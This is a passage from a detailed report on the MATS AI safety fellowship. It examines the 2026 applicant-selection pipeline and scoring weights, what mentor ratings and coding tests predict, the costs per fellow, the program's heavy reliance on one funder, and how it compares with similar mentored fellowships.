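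The old system, in which each stream ran its own process, would have been hard to maintain as MATS grew from 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 to about 2,200 for summer 2026. MATS was still describing that system to applicants in July 2025. The tenth cohort, in summer 2026, was the first in which every applicant had to pass a central review before any stream considered them.

### Where the 2026 figures come from

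Most of the detail about that review comes from an unsigned analysis of selection data at MATS (2026), dated May 10 and hosted separately from MATS's main website. It was meant to help design the selection for autumn 2026. It covers cohorts six to ten, with applicants' names removed, and uses application data, mentors' evaluations, grades for research plans, publications and an opt-in alumni survey. The technical notes refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did a good part of the work.

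The figures are detailed and mostly plausible, and the analyst lists a number of data problems. But the underlying data are private, and the pages are sometimes inconsistent, for instance about when central review began. According to the front page, the tenth cohort was the first to have central review, and streams previously reviewed their own applicants. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports a partial central review in the ninth cohort, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses central review scores from the eighth. Most likely, MATS began scoring applicants centrally before it used the scores to make decisions, and did not use them to determine who reached the streams until summer 2026.

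### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

In the first stage of the 2026 process, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also recommended applicants to particular streams, but these recommendations were not binding.

In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against rubrics, which are written criteria for each grade. MATS combined the grades into a single score, which largely determined who reached the third stage. Those applicants then applied to specific streams. The streams read the applications, often interviewed applicants or gave them work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

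| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Heard from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first screen removed about one in ten applicants, and the scoring removed another 1,187. Together they eliminated 64% of applicants before any stream had reviewed them. The streams then ranked fewer than a quarter of the remaining applicants. The 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list, which makes them a natural comparison group for estimating the fellowship's effect.

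The number of applicants who reached the streams is uncertain. The table gives 804, the description of the process gives the "top ~600", and MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059. The lowest number may cover only the empirical track, for experiments on AI systems, where the funnel shows 638. The higher ones probably include people who arrived by other routes. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mentions 118 low-scoring applicants whom MATS "topped up", and 14 who advanced because of their coding tests. Five of those 14 ended up on a stream's list, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way.

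About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, often along with others. Among everyone who chose each track, the share who got an offer was 6.4% for empirical, 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. In the analyst's table, theory and compute infrastructure had lower pass rates than the empirical track at the first two stages, and theory had higher ones only once its applicants had reached the streams. This contradicts the analyst's statement on the same page that both tracks had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages.

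### How the score works

For empirical applicants, the score combined grades for research skills, technical execution and soft skills:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself an average of three grades:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

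Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matched the streams they had in mind, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant. A lower value reduced only the research part of the score.

An invented applicant, graded from 0 to 1 for simplicity (the real scores ran from 0 to 4), has 0.8 for research skills, 0.7 for machine learning engineering, 0.6 for software engineering, 0.5 for mathematics and 0.6 for soft skills. Her technical execution is 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.63, which adds about 0.22 to her score. Soft skills add 0.09. Her research adds 0.40 if it is directly relevant, 0.34 if it is adjacent and 0.24 if it is distant, for totals of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.55.

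The formula gives relevance a lot of weight. With distant research, even perfect marks on all three technical grades would bring her score only to 0.68, below the 0.71 she would have had in a closer field. A good physicist who wants to move into AI safety therefore starts at a disadvantage. The alternative is to admit people who would spend much of a twelve-week program learning the basics.

MATS chose these weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would best predict whether a stream ranked an applicant. The weight on research skills rose slightly, the weight on mathematics more than tripled, and the weight on machine learning engineering, previously the largest for any technical skill, fell to zero. The zero looks odd for a program full of machine learning experiments, but it may arise because strong engineers also tend to get high grades in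 the other technical skills, and a statistical model can easily give one overlapping skill the credit for another.

The choice of weights seems not to matter much. The analyst measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly picked ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly picked unranked one, so guessing would be 50% accurate. MATS's weights and equal weights for all five grades were both 67% accurate, and the fitted weights were 71% accurate. With only 65 ranked applicants in the sample, these differences are well within the margin of error.

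A single score also hides differences in what each stream needs. Mentors in interpretability streams valued mathematics and research most, while those in control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. Such differences were part of MATS's original case for letting mentors choose, and they are a good reason to use the score only to narrow the pool.

### Matching after the cut

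Applicants and streams could rank each other. Of the 108 people who had accepted an offer at the time of the analysis, 37% went to their first choice and 61% to one of their top three. Eighteen joined a stream that was not on their list, many of them because they had not submitted a list. Of the other 90, 73% joined one of their top three.

MATS now admits some fellows before matching them with mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a "megastream" of mentors who share one application. In the first week, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try out the ones they like for about a week and submit their preferences, and in the second week they get a project and a main mentor. MATS had rejected a similar approach in its appeal. Matching after admission is feasible in the megastream because its mentors work on related problems, so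 a fellow who suits one will probably suit several.

### What mentors' ratings measure

MATS judges how well its selected fellows do mainly by their mentors' ratings. In the fifth cohort, mentors rated fellows an average of 7.4 out of 10 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research judgment and 7.0 for understanding how the work could reduce risk. They thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and nine could found a new research organization.

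Ratings for later cohorts used four somewhat different headings: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, how committed the fellow is to MATS's aims). The average across the four was 7.20 in the sixth cohort, 7.34 in the seventh, 7.16 in the eighth and 7.52 in the ninth. The analyst concludes that changes in the selection process made no visible difference, and that the quality of the applicant pool probably limits the quality of fellows.

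That conclusion is a little too firm. The ninth cohort, which had partial central review, had the highest average score, and 40% of its fellows scored 8 or more, up from 25% in the eighth. The analyst gives the usual range as 25% to 35%, but the shares in the table range from 22% to 40%. The rise from the eighth cohort is larger than chance would normally produce in groups of about 100, but the evaluations and mentors also differed between cohorts, so it is hard to tell whether better selection caused it.

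Steady average ratings don't show that the quality of fellows was steady, either. Mentors judge fellows partly against others they have supervised, and they like the people they chose. After summer 2023, one mentor said he gave 7s and 8s to fellows he was excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously deserved. If most mentors do this, the average will be between 7 and 8 almost regardless of who the fellows are.

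The four ratings also overlap heavily. People often let a general impression of someone color every specific judgment, which psychologists call the halo effect. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* calculates how much of the variation in the four ratings a single underlying factor could account for. The figure would be around 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. It was between 60% and 69% in each of the four cohorts.

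Some of this may reflect real ability rather than a halo, because a capable fellow may well be good at several things. Some may also come from differences in how strictly mentors mark. If a generous mentor marks every fellow high on everything and a strict one marks every fellow low, the same pattern would appear even if each mentor judged the four headings separately. No information about an applicant could predict the part of a rating that comes from the mentor's strictness.

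Reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the program, but these grades correlate only weakly with the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports a correlation of 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Reviewers and mentors may value different things, but the weak correlation makes it hard to treat either the grades or the ratings as a measure of how good a fellow is.

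### The coding test

In the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, an applicant MATS accepted outscored one it did not accept on the CodeSignal test 70% to 78% of the time. But among accepted fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, from samples of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. The pooled correlation is roughly −0.09, with a margin of error of about ±0.14, so any positive relationship among fellows is likely to be very small.

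The analyst's case for dropping the test or giving it less weight is weaker than it looks because of restriction of range. Suppose MATS accepted only people who scored between 550 and 600 on a test marked out of 600. Everyone in the program would be a good programmer, and the remaining differences would be too small to matter. The test would seem useless even if people who scored 300 could not have done the work. MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, so it can't know how they would have done.

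Selection can also create trade-offs among fellows that do not exist among applicants. If some people get in because they code very well and others because they know a lot about AI safety, the best coders in the program will tend to know less about AI safety. The data partly fit this. Test scores correlated negatively with mission alignment in all three cohorts, and with AI safety knowledge in two. Since mentors' ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, a weakness in either area could lower a good programmer's ratings in all of them.

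The results suggest that MATS should not prefer a perfect score to a very good one, but they don't show whether it could safely admit people who can barely program.

### How much an application reveals

Restriction of range affects the 2026 central score in the same way. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one 82% of the time among all empirical applicants, and 68% of the time among those who reached the streams. The 82% figure overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because low scorers mostly never reached a stream and so could not be ranked. The 68% figure probably understates it, because most of the weakest applicants had already been screened out.

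The analyst also writes that the lowest-scoring three fifths of applicants "essentially never" reached the streams, but the table on the same page shows that 16% of the lowest fifth did, as did about 30% of the next two. Only 1% to 3% of these applicants were ranked, compared with 29% of the top fifth. This supports using the score to rule people out, but the score is less useful for choosing among those near the top, since most of the top fifth went unranked too.

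When the analysis appeared, MATS had no mentors' ratings for the 2026 cohort by which to judge whether the streams had chosen well. For the three cohorts before it, the analyst used everything in the applications to predict the ratings: test scores, education, experience and, for the later two, central review scores. Together these explained 8% of the variance in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth, where 100% would mean perfect prediction.

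The text beside these numbers says that applications explain less than 25% of the variance, which two of the three contradict. The front page says "at most ~25%". The true share may still be below 25%, because the samples were small, at 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists even smaller ones for the first two. In samples that size, any set of facts about applicants will seem to explain some of the variance by chance. The later two calculations appear to have used nine facts about each applicant, and nine random numbers would explain around 15%. A standard correction for this leaves nothing for the seventh cohort, roughly 23% for the eighth and roughly 12% for the ninth.

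These figures may be low because ratings are noisy, because the fellows had all passed selection, and because much of what happens in a fellowship depends on the project and on how well mentor and fellow get on. The analyst thinks MATS can at best identify the applicants who are likely to struggle, and that fine distinctions among the top fifth are mostly guesswork. If so, the benefits of MATS's old preference for very hard questions that could separate the best from the very good may not have justified the burden on applicants and mentors.

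It is too early to tell whether a language model grades applications as well as people do. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes a trial on applications from the eighth and ninth cohorts. A language model sorted the skills on each CV into three levels of expertise, and the counts explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings. Scores from the earlier central review, done by people, explained about 17%. The trial left out the full scoring that MATS used in 2026, so, as the analyst says, the comparison is unfair to the new system. Still, MATS had no evidence that the new grades predicted performance when it used them to turn away more than a thousand people.

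### What MATS did next

MATS has kept the central review for the winter 2027 cohort and added to it. According to MATS, applicants now take a 20-minute reasoning test with their general application, in addition to writing two long answers. Empirical applicants who advance then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. MATS has kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment despite the advice about CodeSignal. Applicants on the other tracks go straight to choosing streams.

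The new process takes most people less than 31 hours, but more than the one or two hours that MATS (2026) estimated for the summer 2026 general application. Returning applicants can reuse their answers from earlier in the year. In 2026, returning applicants did better than newcomers, mostly because they got through the early stages more often, which suggests that reapplying is worthwhile.

Once the streams have ranked their applicants, MATS combines the two sets of rankings and sends each successful applicant one offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors and sets no limit on the number of streams a person may apply to. MATS also forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. It checks for violations and may disqualify people for them. The May analysis had recommended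 a clearer policy after finding that applicants whose answers looked machine-written were already at a disadvantage.

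## What a fellow's place costs and how much of it the funder pays

For the ten weeks of autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. That comes to about $11,500 in stipend and up to $18,400 in computing. The terms for January 2027 come to about $17,700 in stipend over twelve weeks and, for fellows on technical tracks, up to $44,000 in computing. Fellows probably leave much of the computing money unspent, because projects on theory or small models need far less than training large models does.

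MATS once focused much more on the stipend and much less on computing. The stipend was $40 an hour in summer 2023. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have attended. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have attended without a stipend. For the next cohort, MATS and AI Safety Support, the host organization that paid the stipends, chose $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not reach anyone deterred by a low stipend, and it knew of one person who had not applied for that reason.

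MATS says the cut allowed it to take about 18 more fellows. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures if all the money came from one budget. The cut saved $4,000 per fellow over ten weeks, or $180,000 across the 45 fellows MATS could otherwise have taken. At $22,400 each, the lowest cost MATS has published for an extra fellow, that would pay for eight more people. The claim makes more sense if the stipends came from a separate budget, since the money that pays 47 people at $40 an hour pays 63 at $30. Open Philanthropy's grant to AI Safety Support for that winter was $732,631, close to the $756,000 that 63 stipends of $12,000 would cost.

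### Coaches and research managers

MATS also employs people to help fellows complete their projects. In summer 2023 it had a team of five coaches, called Scholar Support. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who worked at MATS, reported that 49 of the 60 fellows met with a coach at least once. Those 49 spent an average of 3.4 hours in meetings over the eight weeks, and ten fellows accounted for half of the total meeting time.

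MATS asked fellows how large a grant they would have accepted in place of the coaching. The median answer was $750 and the average was $3,705. One fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo. About 30 people seem to have answered, judging by the totals for a related question, so the average without that answer would have been roughly $2,500.

The coaches did not tell mentors what fellows said to them. Mentors help decide who can stay for the extension, so fellows may hide their problems from them. But this confidentiality meant that mentors learned nothing from the coaches. That autumn, MATS tried another arrangement with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his fellows every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent Perez a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS adopted this model, which it calls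 research management, for most of the winter cohort.

Of the fellows who answered the final survey that winter, 92% had met a research manager. The median fellow valued the meetings at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. Their valuations add up to about $184,000, a little over half of it from fellows.

According to Siviq, which republishes American charities' tax returns, MATS Research paid its two co-executive directors $123,879 and $112,551 in 2024. If research managers had earned as much, $184,000 would have paid three of them for half a year. So by the participants' own estimates, the service was worth roughly what it cost if MATS had about three managers at that pay.

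These estimates are very rough, though. The median fellow said research management let them accomplish 10% more, which would be 40 hours over ten 40-hour weeks. But when MATS asked fellows how many productive hours they had gained, which it considered nearly the same question, the median answer was 10.

A better argument for paying staff to do this is that most mentors would not do it themselves. In summer 2023, 55% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or definitely have refused to give them more time. In the winter, 57% of the mentors who answered a similar question said they would probably not have spent the time.

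### Seminars, the research plan and the extension

Seminars are a cheaper part of the package, and fellows seem to value them less. MATS held 23 in summer 2023 and 12 the following winter. Fellows who filled in optional surveys rated the winter seminars 6.8 out of 10, where 10 meant a talk had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. The median fellow called seminars a small part of the program's value and the office a significant part. The office that winter was Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley where many fellows also lived.

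Every fellow has to write a research plan, and many reused parts of theirs in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individuals working on risks to humanity's future. MATS ran workshops on how to apply. At the start of the winter program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

Fellows needed funding to stay for the four-month extension, and MATS chose them partly by whether they had found it elsewhere, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. That winter 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for extension funding and 30 received it. MATS had accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension by the time it reported the results. Other grantmakers therefore paid a good part of the extension's cost, and that part probably does not appear in the cost per place that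 MATS reports.

The extension can cost more per person than the program itself. Good Ventures lists an October 2024 award of $709,567 to extend the program for up to ten mentors and fellows. That is about $71,000 each, or more if fewer than ten took part.

### Marginal and average cost

The average cost of a fellow is the program's total spending divided by the number of fellows. The marginal cost is what the program would spend on one more. Suppose a cohort costs $1 million for staff, offices and selection, whatever its size, plus $30,000 for each fellow. With 50 fellows, the average cost is $50,000, but a fifty-first would add $30,000.

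MATS mostly publishes marginal costs, from which a donor can work out what a gift would buy. The figures for 2023-24 and summer 2024 come from MATS's Manifund appeal. Kidd gave the summer 2025 figure in a call for donations in late 2024 and the latest figure a year later.

| Cohort | Cost per fellow | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | $22,400 | Marginal cost, calculated afterwards |
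| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Marginal cost, estimated beforehand |
| A cohort of 60 in 2023-24 | About $35,000 | The whole program, without staff time |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Marginal cost, estimated beforehand |
| 2026 | $40,800 | Marginal cost, estimated beforehand |

The marginal cost appears to have risen by 82% in two years. The increase in the stipend from $4,800 to $5,000 a month explains very little of this. MATS has not published a breakdown, but the early figures may leave out the stipend, which AI Safety Support paid from its own grant. At $12,000, the stipend would account for nearly all of the difference between the $22,400 and $35,000 figures for 2023-24. If it was left out, an extra fellow cost about $34,400 that winter, and the rise to $40,800 is only 19%. The summer program also grew from ten weeks to twelve, which is 20% more time to house and feed people.

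It is also unclear how much staff time the later figures include. MATS excludes it from the $35,000 for 2023-24, but staff costs depend on the number of fellows. MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers for the larger cohort it expected in summer 2024. Leaving out staff therefore gives about the right marginal cost for one more fellow, but underestimates the cost per fellow of adding fifty.

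The 2026 cost of a place is probably already out of date for winter 2027. The stipend is about $6,000 higher than in autumn 2026, and the computing limit is about $26,000 higher.

### What the two-year grant can pay for

The awards give a rough idea of the average cost per fellow. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 funding, including a companion grant to AI Safety Support, came to about $3.4 million, or $53,600 for each of the 63 fellows that winter. This probably overstates the cohort's cost, because MATS said in its appeal that a recent Open Philanthropy grant covered a year of running costs. The awards for the sixth and seventh cohorts, which included money for extensions and research, come to between $61,000 and $66,000 per fellow if the two cohorts had about 144 fellows.

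The two-year grant provides $11.8 million a year, or about $59,000 each for 200 fellows. For the roughly 175 fellows who took part in 2025, it would be closer to $68,000 each.

At $40,800 each, 200 fellows would cost $8.2 million. That would leave $3.7 million a year for permanent staff, offices and other costs that do not depend on the number of fellows. That amount is plausible, given that MATS Research spent $1.3 million on pay and benefits in 2024 and has grown a lot since.

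This grant doesn't cover the plans for 2026. Three cohorts of 120 would be 360 fellows, and at $40,800 each they would cost $14.7 million, which is $2.9 million more than the grant provides in a year. Fixed costs of another $3.7 million would bring the total to $18.4 million and the shortfall to $6.5 million. If MATS instead takes 300 fellows a year, as it now says it will, the shortfall would be about $4.1 million. Growing to 360 fellows would lower the average cost per fellow to about $51,000 but raise the total cost by more than half.

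### What filled the gap

Most of the extra money seems to have come from the same funder. Of the $20.0 million it paid MATS in 2025, $8.2 million was in addition to the first half of the two-year grant. If at least half of that was available for the 2026 cohorts, it would cover the shortfall for 300 fellows.

MATS had also started 2025 with $3.2 million in cash. Its 2025 accounts are not public yet, so the figures below are rough. It had about $24 million to spend that year, and 175 fellows at $60,000 to $70,000 each would have cost $10.5 million to $12.3 million. That would leave about $12 million or more at the end of the year, before the second half of the grant arrived. On these assumptions, MATS could pay for three cohorts in 2026 without a new large donor. The surplus may have been smaller, because some of the money was probably for longer extensions or later years.

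MATS's published donor list shows only one gift for 2026, access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS values at $120,000. The list is incomplete for that year because it does not yet include any cash gifts.

### The other donors

Other donors gave MATS about $430,000 in cash in 2025, not counting the last transfer from BERI. That is enough for ten or eleven fellows at the current marginal cost. The two largest gifts were $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $68,294 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

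In 2024 Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, contributed $584,000, more than any other donor outside the Coefficient Giving group on MATS's published list. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, gave $70,000. Anthropic, Google and Thinking Machines, an AI company, have provided computing credits. MATS values Anthropic's at $35,000 and Google's at $100,000. These gifts are small for a program that allows each fellow thousands of dollars a month for computing.

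Donors on Manifund paid for 8.5 extra MATS fellows in the winter of 2023-24 and about 11 altogether by late 2024. At the marginal costs MATS gave at the time, that would be roughly $250,000. The gifts probably did add fellows, because MATS was short of money that winter and turned away good applicants. Each extra fellow cost the donors little because the main funder had already paid for the staff and offices, so the gifts made a bigger difference than their total suggests.

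The Survival and Flourishing Fund could easily have given MATS more. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how it divided $34.3 million from Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at an organization, and an algorithm combines their estimates. MATS received 0.8% of the money, all of it from the evaluators on the main track, while three or four other recipients got more than $1.5 million each. The fund does not explain individual amounts, but one likely reason for MATS's small share is that an extra dollar looks less valuable at an organization that already has a rich funder.

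### The funder's share

Neither MATS nor Coefficient Giving has published the share of the program's budget that the funder pays. A range can be estimated from the money MATS received, and the donor list seems complete enough to use. The gifts it lists for 2024 total $6,248,394. Revenue on that year's tax return is almost exactly $60,000 higher, and the return also shows that others owed MATS $60,000 at the end of the year, which could explain the difference.

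The main uncertainty is how much of the money that BERI passed on came from Open Philanthropy. The low estimate below assumes none of it did, and the high estimate assumes all of it did. Both estimates for 2024 include the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support for MATS that year, because that grant paid for part of the same program.

| Year | Funder's money | All money | Low estimate | High estimate |
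|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.1 million to $8.6 million | $9.3 million | 76% | 92% |
| 2025 | $20.0 million to $20.5 million | $20.9 million | 96% | 98% |
| Both years | $27.1 million to $29.1 million | $30.2 million | 90% | 96% |

Open Philanthropy's share for 2024 is probably nearer the high estimate, because its grants to BERI in late 2023 were much larger than any other funding BERI is known to have received for MATS. The estimates are shares of income, and some of the 2025 income will pay for fellows in 2026 or later. They also leave out the living costs that the Long-Term Future Fund paid during extensions and any donations made directly to AI Safety Support. Including those would lower the share a little.

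On its tax return, by contrast, MATS Research counts $5.9 million of the $6.3 million it received in 2024 as public support, the broad backing a charity must show to keep its status. Most of Open Philanthropy's money reached MATS through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that manages accounts for donors. Tax rules treat gifts from such a charity as public support, even if all the money originally came from the same couple.

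### Is it a problem to have one main funder?

The most obvious danger is that the funding stops. MATS Research had $3.4 million left at the end of 2024, but donors had earmarked $2.9 million of it. The remaining $439,000 would have lasted less than two months at that year's rate of spending. MATS keeps little in reserve on purpose. In the winter 2023-24 retrospective, its staff wrote that they were unlikely to save much for later programs when the money could support another fellow in the next one. This is sensible if good applicants are plentiful and the funder is reliable, but it would leave MATS little time to adjust if Coefficient Giving cut its funding.

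MATS could manage a moderate funding cut. It was short of money in both 2023 cohorts and responded by giving mentors fewer places than they wanted. Shrinking would be harder now that MATS runs three cohorts a year, supports extensions of up to a year, and has more permanent staff. Suddenly losing the main grant would affect fellows halfway through their research.

The second worry is that one funder's opinions narrow the research. The number of places depends partly on what funders think of the mentors, and those opinions now mostly reflect one team's view of the field. The extension used to provide an outside check, because a fellow who had won a grant elsewhere had convinced someone other than MATS that the project was worthwhile. The check was weaker when the grant came from Open Philanthropy, which was already paying for the program.

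Little in the program's record shows such narrowing so far. MATS has added governance, security and biosecurity, and reduced the share of interpretability, while its dependence on the funder grew. But these changes match the funder's interests fairly well, so they don't rule out narrowing. The clearest sign of a problem would be a good research agenda that MATS wanted to support but couldn't. Outsiders can't see such cases, though general support should make them rarer.

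There is also a good case for having a main funder. MATS Research reported no spending on fundraising in 2024. If it needed twenty donors to raise the same budget, it would have to write twenty proposals and meet twenty sets of conditions, probably using staff who now support fellows. Small donors would struggle to judge dozens of research agendas, and some would copy the largest funder anyway.

MATS says it seeks money from several sources, but in late 2025 Kidd remarked that it was already well funded by Coefficient Giving, which gave other donors a reason to send their money elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many fellows and praises the program highly, made only a token donation in one Manifund round because he thought MATS was too large an opportunity for that kind of fund. In 2024 MATS raised money for its summer cohort and then announced that it needed no more for that season.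 Open Philanthropy made its awards for the cohort in May and June. A donor who had given shortly before might wonder whether the gift had paid for an additional fellow or saved Open Philanthropy money.

So the dependence tends to reinforce itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to make its grantees more independent. These pledges pay out when an organization raises money from others. MATS's $289,000 from the fund did not include one.

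Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund is now less separate from Open Philanthropy than it was. For its 2026 round, it lists Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Open Philanthropy, as a funder alongside Tallinn. The fund's evaluators still reach their own conclusions, so a grant would give MATS a second opinion on its work, but part of the money might come from Moskovitz.

Other donors would have to give $4.6 million a year, more than ten times what they gave in 2025, to bring Coefficient Giving's share of an $18.4 million budget down to three quarters. Only a few AI safety funders could give that much, including Longview Philanthropy and, if it spends as much as expected, the OpenAI Foundation. Money from the OpenAI Foundation would make MATS less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would raise a question about conflicts of interest, since many fellows study the dangers of OpenAI's models.

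## Other mentored fellowships with the same funder

MATS gets most of the money, but Open Philanthropy has also supported at least eight other programs that pair newcomers with mentors. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists three awards from April and May 2025: $1,686,290 to PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety; $350,000 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in Massachusetts; and $244,728 to the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* lists a fourth, of about $2,344,072, to ERA in Cambridge, England. The four awards total $4.6 million, about a fifth of MATS's two-year grant from May 2025.

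The table compares these four with four programs in Berkeley and London. The terms are for 2026 or early 2027, except Chicago's, which are from 2025.

| Program | Place | Length and size | Aimed at | How fellows get a mentor or project | Work | Grants for the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Anyone aged 18 or over | ERA matches them after admission | Technical, governance, technical governance | $2,344,072 (2025), which also paid for a conference |
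| PIBBSS | Cape Town; London in summer 2026 | About 3 months, about 20 fellows | PhD and postdoctoral researchers | Matching takes place during the interviews | The fellow's own field applied to AI safety | $1,686,290 (2025) |
| CBAI | Cambridge, Massachusetts | 9 weeks in summer, 10 in spring | People committed to AI safety | Fellows work with established researchers | Technical and governance | $350,000 (2025) |
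| Existential Risk Laboratory | University of Chicago | One summer | Undergraduate and graduate students | Students do independent projects | AI and other existential risks | $244,728 (2025) |
| Astra | Berkeley, some fellows in London | 5 months | People moving into full-time safety work | Constellation pairs them with mentors, who help them choose a project | Technical, strategy and governance | $617,000, plus part of a larger grant |
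| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks, teams of 3 or 4 | People about to join technical safety teams | Participants rank projects in the first week | Technical | $288,732, plus part of a larger grant |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks, about 25 fellows; at least 15 weeks from January 2027 | Students and researchers | Applicants apply to named mentors | Technical, governance, biosecurity | $866,446 (2024) |
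| GovAI | London | 3 months | Early-career to experienced people | Fellows pick a topic or take a partner's project | Governance | None of its own |

Stipends differ less when program length and housing are considered. ERA pays £10,000 for ten weeks, or £1,000 a week, and LASR Labs pays £15,000 for thirteen weeks, or about £1,150 a week. PIBBSS pays $3,000 a month in Cape Town but also houses its fellows. Astra pays the most, at $8,400 a month, or about $1,900 a week, compared with about $1,500 a week at MATS in January 2027. Astra's current terms don't mention housing, which its first cohort received on top of a stipend.

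### How the designs differ

ERA admits fellows before finding them mentors, the reverse of the order MATS used for most of its history. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes an application of short essays that takes about two hours. Roughly the top fifth of applicants get an interview, and the best of those get a second, shorter interview, at which stage ERA also contacts their references. After making offers, ERA helps the new fellows develop project ideas and matches them with mentors. Applicants don't need to know which researcher they want to work for, which suits the lawyers, economists and security specialists ERA hopes to attract. But ERA then has to find a suitable supervisor for everyone it has admitted.

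One of ERA's three tracks is technical AI governance, the study of how a regulator could measure and check what AI developers do. A fellow might work on ways to verify how much computing a company uses without exposing its secrets. The winter program was eight weeks long in 2026, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, and is ten weeks long in 2027. ERA also offers its best fellows funded positions of six months or more.

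PIBBSS recruits people who score lower under the MATS formula because their research was in a distant field. It looks for neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, philosophers and ecologists, mostly with a doctorate or close to one, and asks them to apply their own field to AI safety. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes the aim as finding useful parallels between intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems. Choosing such people is riskier, because an analogy from ecology may be no use to anyone building AI, and three months is a short time for a biologist to find that out. The possible gain is an approach that people already in AI safety would not have thought of.

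PIBBSS is short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. PrincInt ran the summer 2026 program in London, with a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing, and then opened its first cohort in the Southern Hemisphere, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Applicants develop a proposal and are matched with a mentor over three stages of interviews, so they arrive with a project.

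At LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), teams of three or four participants share a supervisor and write one paper. Participants spend the first week reading and criticizing several possible projects, then say which they prefer, and the staff sort them into teams. They spend the other twelve weeks writing the paper and submitting it. This probably makes good use of a supervisor's time, because each team has only one project to discuss. It also pushes people to finish, and LASR reports three papers in 2025 at the main NeurIPS conference, one of the most competitive in machine learning. But participants have less freedom to pursue their own questions, and employers can't easily tell who did what in a paper by four newcomers.

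In 2025, Pivotal began having applicants apply to named mentors, so that an experienced researcher had already thought about the project when the fellow arrived. Before that, it had selected fellows first and matched them with mentors later, as ERA still does. A year later, MATS moved partly in the opposite direction by scoring all applicants centrally before any stream saw them. Pivotal seems to have made its change because projects were poorly defined, and MATS because its mentors had too many applications to review.

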